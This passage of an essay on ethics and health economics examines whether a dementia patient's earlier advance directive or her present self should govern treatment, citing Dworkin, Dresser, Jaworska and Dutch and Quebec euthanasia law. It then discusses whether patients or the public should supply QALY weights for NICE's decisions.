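S wants nothing now, so removing her tube would not go against her current wishes, but a patient with dementia may still want many things. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she painted the same picture over and over. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

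In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when she was competent, Margo signed a document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she should have no treatment for any other life-threatening illness. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. The document shows what she would have chosen, so no predictor is needed.

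Dworkin thinks the doctors should withhold the antibiotics, whether they want to respect her autonomy or serve her best interests. He distinguishes experiential interests, which people have in things they enjoy, such as a good meal or a game of softball, from critical interests, which they have in whatever they think makes their lives good as a whole, such as being close to their children or doing worthwhile work. Critical interests are much like personal welfare values. Someone who loses her taste for softball need not think she is missing anything, but she would think it a mistake to stop caring about her children.

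Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But Dworkin thinks she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her old opinions are the only ones of this kind she has. If she believed that years of dementia would spoil her life, then in his view those years are bad for her, however pleasant she finds them. He makes a similar argument about autonomy, which he values because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can now do this only through the decisions she has already made. Dworkin admits that letting such a happy woman die might seem unforgivable, but he says that anyone who saves her violates her autonomy.

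His argument gives authority to the wishes Margo held when she could last judge her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), gives more weight to Margo as she is now, because she is the one who will live or die. Dresser points out that many people take life a day at a time and are not trying to make it a coherent story with a fitting end. People who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and doctors do not have to inform them as they would before an operation. They also cannot take the decision back if dementia turns out better than they feared. Dresser would let doctors withhold treatment that burdens a patient or that prolongs the life of someone who is barely conscious, but neither condition applies to Margo.

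Dworkin could answer the objection that Margo knew too little by imagining that she had spent twenty years nursing people with dementia and wrote, "I know I may be happy, and I still don't want it." Dresser would probably still want to treat her, so they disagree less about evidence than about whether someone may give up a later life she would enjoy, when the self who would enjoy it cannot object in the terms Dworkin requires.

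It is easier to believe that dementia has changed Margo a great deal than that it has made her a different person. If she were a different person, her directive would be an order about somebody else, which would settle the question. But it would also follow that her husband has lost his wife even though he is not a widower, and that someone other than Margo is living on her pension.

### Can patients with dementia still have values?

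Both sides tend to assume that Margo now has only pleasures and wants. Agnieszka Jaworska questions this in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). In her view, people value something only if they think it is worth caring about and think they would be making a mistake if they stopped caring. They don't need to remember their past or see their lives as stories. Many patients in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things in this way. One of her examples is Dr B, who took pride in helping with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler.

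Dr B could lack the capacity to consent to treatment, because he might be unable to compare the risks of two drugs, and still have values that bear on the decision. Jaworska thinks carers should then help him live by those values and work out the steps that he no longer can. On her view, he has authority over what matters in his life, even though others have to decide how to achieve it, and he loses that authority only when he can no longer value anything.

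Firlik's description does not show whether Margo had reached that point. If she liked the feel of the brush and didn't mind when someone threw the painting away, she was probably just enjoying herself. If she kept working at a painting because she wanted to get it right, she valued it, and Dworkin's premise that only her old values remain would be false. A carer who spent every day with her could probably tell the difference, but a doctor who first met her when she had pneumonia could easily mistake slow speech for a lack of values.

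Hawkins reaches a similar conclusion about treatment by another route. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014), she rejects three arguments that move from a patient's past desires to the claim that it would be good for her to die. One appeals to the shape of a life, since a life may be better as a whole if it does not end in a long decline. But if an option's value to a patient depends on how it affects her once it is part of her life, as Hawkins assumes in her later work on Dave, then several happy years are good for Margo. This conclusion is only about Margo's good, so it does not depend on which self has authority. Someone who accepts it could still think that Margo had the right to refuse those years, just as Dave did.

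Pragmatic subjectivists would have to choose in this dispute between Margo's earlier authority and her current values. She was competent when she signed, so agent sovereignty favours Dworkin's view. But if she still values her painting, antibiotics are good for her by a standard she has now. The consent test does not help them choose, since only the earlier Margo could have passed or failed it.

If she can no longer value anything, pragmatic subjectivism leaves the doctors with her old values or with none. They could defend following the directive as respect for the woman who wrote it, but it would be much harder to justify as being for the good of the happy woman in front of them.

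### A request to die

Margo refuses treatment in her document, but some people use theirs to ask for euthanasia. In 2016 a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. The woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in such a home, but only when she thought the time was right. In the home she sometimes said that she wanted to die, and at other times that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman tried to get up during the procedure, her family held her while the doctor finished.

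Five bodies ruled on the case over four years, according to *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands*. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, arguing that she should have checked whether the woman still wanted to die. A district court acquitted her in 2019, and the country's highest court upheld the acquittal in April 2020 (Associated Press, 2020).

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will, if it asks for euthanasia in that situation and the other legal requirements are met. Two of its points deal directly with the conflict between earlier and present wishes:

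- The doctor may interpret the request in the light of other evidence of what the patient intended, and need not go by the wording alone.
- The doctor must not carry it out if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she had in mind.

A medical disciplinary court had held that a written request must be clear as it stands, without interpretation, but the Supreme Court rejected this in a separate ruling. The stricter rule would have protected patients from doctors who read too much into an ambiguous sentence. It would also have denied many people their wishes because they had expressed them badly on paper, even though they had made them plain to everyone.

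The patient must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Dementia alone can cause such suffering, but Margo seems not to have suffered, so a Dutch doctor could not have given her euthanasia however clearly she had asked for it. Dutch law therefore lets people request death in advance, but only for a time when their life has become terrible. Dworkin goes further and thinks that a pleasant life with dementia can be bad for someone who would have despised it.

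The ruling gives present wishes less weight when they are about the procedure itself. Because a patient with advanced dementia may behave unpredictably, the court allowed doctors to give her medication beforehand. It also thought it wise to consult two independent doctors instead of one. In November 2020 the committees that review Dutch euthanasia cases relaxed their guidance to match, as DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported. However, a doctor who has already decided that the request applies may treat a patient's resistance as a symptom, when it is the only objection she can still make.

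Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since October 2024. The Government of Quebec restricts them to people who can still consent to care and whom a doctor has diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity. This partly answers Dresser's complaint that people sign directives in ignorance, because someone with early Alzheimer's disease has some experience of the condition she is writing about. Éducaloi's *Requesting medical aid in dying ahead of time* explains that she cannot put the request in the same document as her instructions about life-prolonging treatment.

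*Quebec's advance-request MAID program presents a complex example for other jurisdictions*, from The Gentle Light, reports more than 2,100 approved advance requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID). Canada's federal criminal law still does not permit these requests, but Quebec has told its prosecutors not to charge doctors who follow the provincial rules.

Sandra Demontigny, who is 46 and has early-onset Alzheimer's disease, is one of the people who have signed. She told CJME, a Canadian radio station, that one of her conditions concerns whether she can remember her children. Quebec also requires doctors to believe that the patient is suffering when the time comes. If Demontigny no longer recognizes her children but is delighted whenever they visit, her doctors will have to decide whether this is the state she wanted to avoid.

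## Should patients or the public say how bad an illness is?

Sandra Demontigny's doctors will have to judge how one woman feels about her life. A health service has to make similar judgments for thousands of people at once when it decides which treatments to pay for, and it uses a number for how bad each illness is. That number depends on whether researchers ask patients or the public. People who live with an illness often think it is less bad than people who only imagine having it, perhaps partly because the illness has changed what they care about.

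### From a questionnaire to a QALY

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are good enough value for the National Health Service in England. It prefers to measure adults' health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). Patients say how much trouble they have in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five answers for each area, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health.

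Researchers then ask other people how bad these states are. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report interviews with 1,200 adults chosen to represent the UK population. The interviewers used the time trade-off, which measures how many years of life a person would give up to avoid a state. If a woman thinks seven years in full health would be just as good as ten years in severe pain, she would give up three years to avoid the pain, and its weight for her is 7/10 = 0.7. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest. States that people consider worse than death get weights below 0.

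An economist calculates QALYs by multiplying each weight by the time a patient spends in that state. A man who lives for ten years with a weight of 0.7 has 7 QALYs. If a drug raises the weight to 0.8 and he lives no longer, he gains 1 QALY. If the drug costs £20,000 more than his present treatment, it costs £20,000 per QALY gained. NICE (2026) has raised the range it uses to judge value for money to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, so this drug would look like good value. In practice, NICE discounts future years by 3.5 per cent a year, which would make the drug's cost per QALY slightly higher.

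### How far apart are patients and the public?

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected their lives to be hard to bear. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on good relationships. But nearly half did not rate their quality of life as good, and someone who calls her life excellent might still give up several years of it to be able to walk.

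In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) used the time trade-off to measure how people value life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes from the bowel into a bag. They surveyed 195 patients by post, including 100 whose colostomies surgeons had since reversed, and 567 members of the public online. Current patients gave life with a colostomy a much higher weight than former patients did. Former patients gave it a weight similar to the public's, even though they had lived with one.

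In *QALYs versus Experience*, a lecture that discusses these results, Kahneman (2008) says that former patients reported twice the loss that current patients did. For example, if current patients would give up one year in ten, former patients would give up two. Yet mood differed little or not at all between people with a colostomy, people who used to have one and people who had never had one. Kahneman says he finds this almost impossible to believe.

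The gap is smaller for some illnesses. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, about 200 people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and 221 members of the public valued the same descriptions of the disease. Patients gave severe disease an average weight of 0.73 and the public gave it 0.65, but for mild disease the weights were almost identical (0.87 and 0.88). About 30 per cent of the patients would not give up any length of life to avoid severe disease, compared with 10 per cent of the public. Some of the gap may therefore come from patients' reluctance to give up life for any reason, rather than from seeing the disease as milder.

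Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that patients in pain gave it lower weights than other people did, meaning that they judged it to be worse, which is the reverse of the usual gap. The researchers had expected healthy people to underestimate the severity of conditions with no clear outward sign. If a health service switched to patients' weights, then, not every illness would look milder.

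### Why do the answers differ?

Adaptation probably explains part of the gap. Patients with a colostomy learn to change the bag quickly, find out what they can eat, and stop thinking about the bag for most of the day. Healthy people who overlook this are making a factual mistake about what their own lives would be like with a colostomy.

Patients may also have changed their values, like the woman in Hall's example. A dancer with severe arthritis may come to care more about teaching than performing, and so be willing to give up fewer years of life for a cure. A healthy dancer who would give up many more years isn't necessarily mistaken about arthritis. She may know that she would come to love teaching if she had it, but care most about performing now.

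Patients may also have changed how they use a rating scale. Researchers call this response shift, although many also use the term for changes in values. Suarez-Almazor and Cox asked 358 people to rate their health before a hip or knee replacement, and to rate that earlier state again after surgery. The average rating was 56.1 before surgery and 45.3 looking back. If a typical patient rated her health at 70 after surgery, she would have gained about 14 points from her original rating, but about 25 from her retrospective one. She may have learned from having a good knee how bad the old one was, or she may have misremembered it.

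A change in how patients use a rating scale could hide an improvement in their health. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, a small group of patients with spinal cord injuries expected their health ratings to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews, but the ratings rose by only 0.06. The patients may have adapted less than they had hoped, or they may have expected more of themselves as they recovered and so given the same rating to a better state.

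The time trade-off should suffer less from this problem, since a year is the same length for everyone. A woman who has become more generous about what counts as an 8 has no reason to give up fewer years. But she must still compare her state with full health, which she may remember badly. According to Kahneman, people with colostomies remembered their earlier lives as much happier than they probably were. That error should have made them give up more years to get those lives back, so it cannot explain why they gave up fewer than the former patients did.

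Healthy people may also think too narrowly about what they would lose. Kahneman believes that when researchers ask a sighted person about blindness, they are measuring how much she fears it. She pictures the day she loses her sight rather than an ordinary day five years later, when she is thinking about something else.

Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues found in *It must be awful for them* that ratings of a condition depend partly on the rater's own health. A man with severe lung disease might see a moderate form as a relief, while a healthy man would see it as a disaster. They therefore suggest that the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings may reflect a difference in perspective, with neither group simply overvaluing or undervaluing the condition.

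The former colostomy patients' answers are the hardest to explain, because these people had lived with a colostomy themselves. Smith and colleagues suggest that they misremembered the experience and worked out what it must have been like from a theory about colostomies. But they may have adapted less at the time, since someone who expects to get rid of a colostomy in six months has less reason to get used to it. Or they may remember it well enough but care again about things that mattered less to them when they were ill. Comparing different groups of people at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

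### What the choice of weight changes

Suppose the public gives an illness a weight of 0.6 and patients with it give it 0.85. One treatment would cure the illness for ten years without changing how long patients live. Another would not cure it but would let patients live ten years longer.

| | Public's weight (0.6) | Patients' weight (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years free of the illness | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.85) = 1.5 QALYs |
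| Ten more years with the illness | 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs | 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 QALYs |

Ignoring discounting, if the cure costs £60,000, its cost per QALY is £15,000 using the public's weight and £40,000 using the patients'. If the treatment that prolongs life costs £240,000, its cost per QALY is £40,000 using the public's weight and about £28,000 using the patients'. A health service that would pay up to £35,000 per QALY would therefore fund only the cure if it used the public's weight, and only the life-prolonging treatment if it used the patients'.

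Patients who say they are doing well therefore weaken their own case for a cure but strengthen the case for keeping them alive. The second effect matters a great deal to disabled people who fear that officials think their lives are hardly worth saving. An advocate who used a high quality-of-life weight to argue for keeping patients alive and a low one to argue for curing them would be asking the health service to value the same life in two different ways.

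NICE's rule about severe illness can complicate this. Its committees multiply the QALYs from a treatment by 1.7 if patients without the treatment would lose at least 18 QALYs compared with healthy people of the same age, and by 1.2 if they would lose between 12 and 18. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives a simplified example of 20-year-olds who will live to 70 with an illness instead of to 80 in full health. Without the illness they would have 60 QALYs left. Using the public's weight of 0.6, they have 50 × 0.6 = 30 and lose 30, so the multiplier is 1.7. Using the patients' weight of 0.85, they have 42.5 and lose 17.5, so it is 1.2.

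With the multipliers, and again without discounting, the ten extra years count as 6 × 1.7 = 10.2 by the public's weight and 8.5 × 1.2 = 10.2 by the patients'. The patients' weight no longer gives the extra years a higher value, because it makes the illness count as less severe and so lowers the multiplier. Ten years free of the illness count as 6.8 by the public's weight and only 1.8 by the patients'. With these numbers, switching to the patients' own weight would greatly weaken their claim to a cure without strengthening their claim to treatment that extends their lives.

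NICE has recently produced a similar effect by replacing one set of public weights with another. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new UK weights, which replace those collected from the public in the early 1990s. Economists recalculated 39 earlier decisions and found that patients had more QALYs in total under the new weights, with or without the new medicine. The median cost per QALY fell by 12 per cent for cancer medicines but rose by 59 per cent for medicines that treat other conditions without prolonging life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis.

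The second figure comes from only 11 estimates. NICE doesn't expect much harm to patients, since small price cuts could make up for the change. Lamb, writing for the British drug industry's trade body, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines, but the companies he represents also have an interest in avoiding price cuts. The public gives relatively more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities in the new survey than in the older one. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* suggests that new survey methods may partly explain the differences, so they don't necessarily show that people's values have changed.

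### The case for the public

According to NICE's *Modular update*, patients report their own health, but a representative sample of the UK public supplies the weights for health states. The health economist Brouwer says that weights for EQ-5D states typically reflect the preferences of the general public, often in a particular country. Sweden has been an exception. In its 2003 guidelines, the country's drug reimbursement agency preferred weights from people who had the condition.

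One argument for asking the public is that taxpayers bear the cost. They are also potential patients, so they can think of the health service as insurance and decide what they most want it to protect them from. But taxpayers could decide how much to spend on each QALY and still leave it to patients to say how many QALYs a treatment would give them. Similarly, a man who pays for his mother's hearing aid may set the budget, but she knows how much it helps.

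A better argument for asking the public is that somebody has to compare illnesses. If people with arthritis rate only arthritis and people with asthma rate only asthma, officials can't be sure that the two groups would give up years of life for the same reasons. One group may be older or more religious, or have more young children. A representative sample of the public can rate both illnesses, and no patient group can then increase its share of the budget by exaggerating.

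A drawback of using the public's valuations is that officials judge patients' lives partly by other people's values. If most of the public dreads needing help to wash, they will give that state a low value even if the people in it mind being tired all day much more. Kahneman notes that energy matters a great deal to people when they assess their own lives but counts for much less in the public's valuations. The EQ-5D has no question about energy, so patients would have no direct way to correct this even if they valued its states themselves.

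### The case for patients, and for experience

Patients know what the illness is like, and treatment is supposed to improve their lives. Haybron and Tiberius's consent test seems to favour patients for this reason. A health service that refuses to prolong a woman's life because strangers rate it at 0.6 cannot easily claim to judge her good by her own standard.

The same principle may favour the public when a programme prevents an illness. People are healthy when they receive a vaccine, and avoiding the illness may be worth 4 QALYs by their present values, even if curing it would be worth only 1.5 to those who already have it. The healthy people would first need to hear how well patients adapt, since the test assumes moderately informed people. Many would then probably fear the illness less. Those who still wanted to avoid it because they cared about dancing would no longer be making a mistake.

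Current patients' weights may not be the right ones for valuing a cure either, because a cure may change their values again. Former colostomy patients reported twice the loss that current patients did. If the same were true of the illness in the table, people would give it 0.85 while they had it and 0.7 after the cure, so the value they put on ten years without it would rise from 1.5 QALYs to 3. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* considers cured patients as another source of weights. They have been both ill and well, but officials who relied on them would have to decide whether they remembered their illness accurately.

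Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, would rather not use anyone's preferences to judge how bad an illness is. They distinguish decision utility, which concerns what people want, from experienced utility, which concerns how an outcome feels as people live through it. They argue that economists are unlikely to learn much about the second from the first, and should try to measure experience more directly. Researchers could prompt patients to record how they feel through the day, as Riis and colleagues did with people on dialysis.

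Measuring only mood would remove the problem of fear, but a health service that did so might conclude that reversing a colostomy does patients no good. Yet people with colostomies would accept shorter lives to be without them, perhaps because they care about privacy or about being able to work without planning every hour around a toilet. Dolan acknowledges in *Thinking about it* that people are often willing to sacrifice many years of life to be rid of conditions to which their moods seem largely to adapt. An official who replied that these patients were already cheerful enough would be using a hedonist's standard, whether or not the patients shared it.

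Kahneman also doubts that there are stable preferences to measure. If the value people put on a state depends on their own situation when they consider it, economists who look for a single true weight may be like the physicists who tried to measure the ether, which did not exist. But a health service cannot wait for a better theory, because if it doesn't choose a weight openly, the way it spends its budget will still favour some patients over others.

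### Could a panel decide?

Hausman objects to valuing health by anybody's preferences. In *Health, Well-Being, and Quality of Life*, Lalumera (2025) reports Hausman's example of a person who would choose ten years in poor health over seven in perfect health because she needs the time to finish a long project. In a time trade-off, her answer would give her poor health a weight above 0.7, though her project has nothing to do with how healthy she is. Preferences can also reflect ignorance or prejudice. In a 2010 study of the worldwide burden of disease, people rated dependence on cannabis as more limiting than severe intellectual disability.

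He proposes that medical experts, health workers and patients' representatives should work out the weights together. They could correct the mistake about cannabis and ask a patient what she meant when she refused to give up a single year. But they would still have to agree on how bad pain is compared with being unable to walk. If the doctors outnumber the patients, or speak with more confidence, the panel may end up using the doctors' values.

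Lalumera worries more about letting patients' adaptation determine what counts as illness. She has had poor sight in one eye since childhood and now considers her vision normal, but she does not conclude that doctors should stop treating children with the same condition. She would also keep trying to make chemotherapy less unpleasant, even though patients get used to it. She thinks medicine needs a stable standard of health, and that a patient who thrives with an illness can tell the doctor so and decline treatment.

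That works for a treatment the health service already funds, since a contented patient can refuse it. It does not help a patient who wants to live longer if the service has decided, by someone else's standard, that her extra years are worth too little to pay for. Officials also cannot take every high rating at face value, since some patients may have come to expect too little from a service that has long neglected them.

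A health service could get some of the benefits of both sources by showing members of the public what patients with each illness report, including those who never adapt, before asking the public for weights. It could also publish what each treatment would cost per QALY using the patients' weights. For the illness in the table, a committee would then see that patients value the cure much less than the public does, and the extra years much more. It could ask the patients why before rejecting either treatment.
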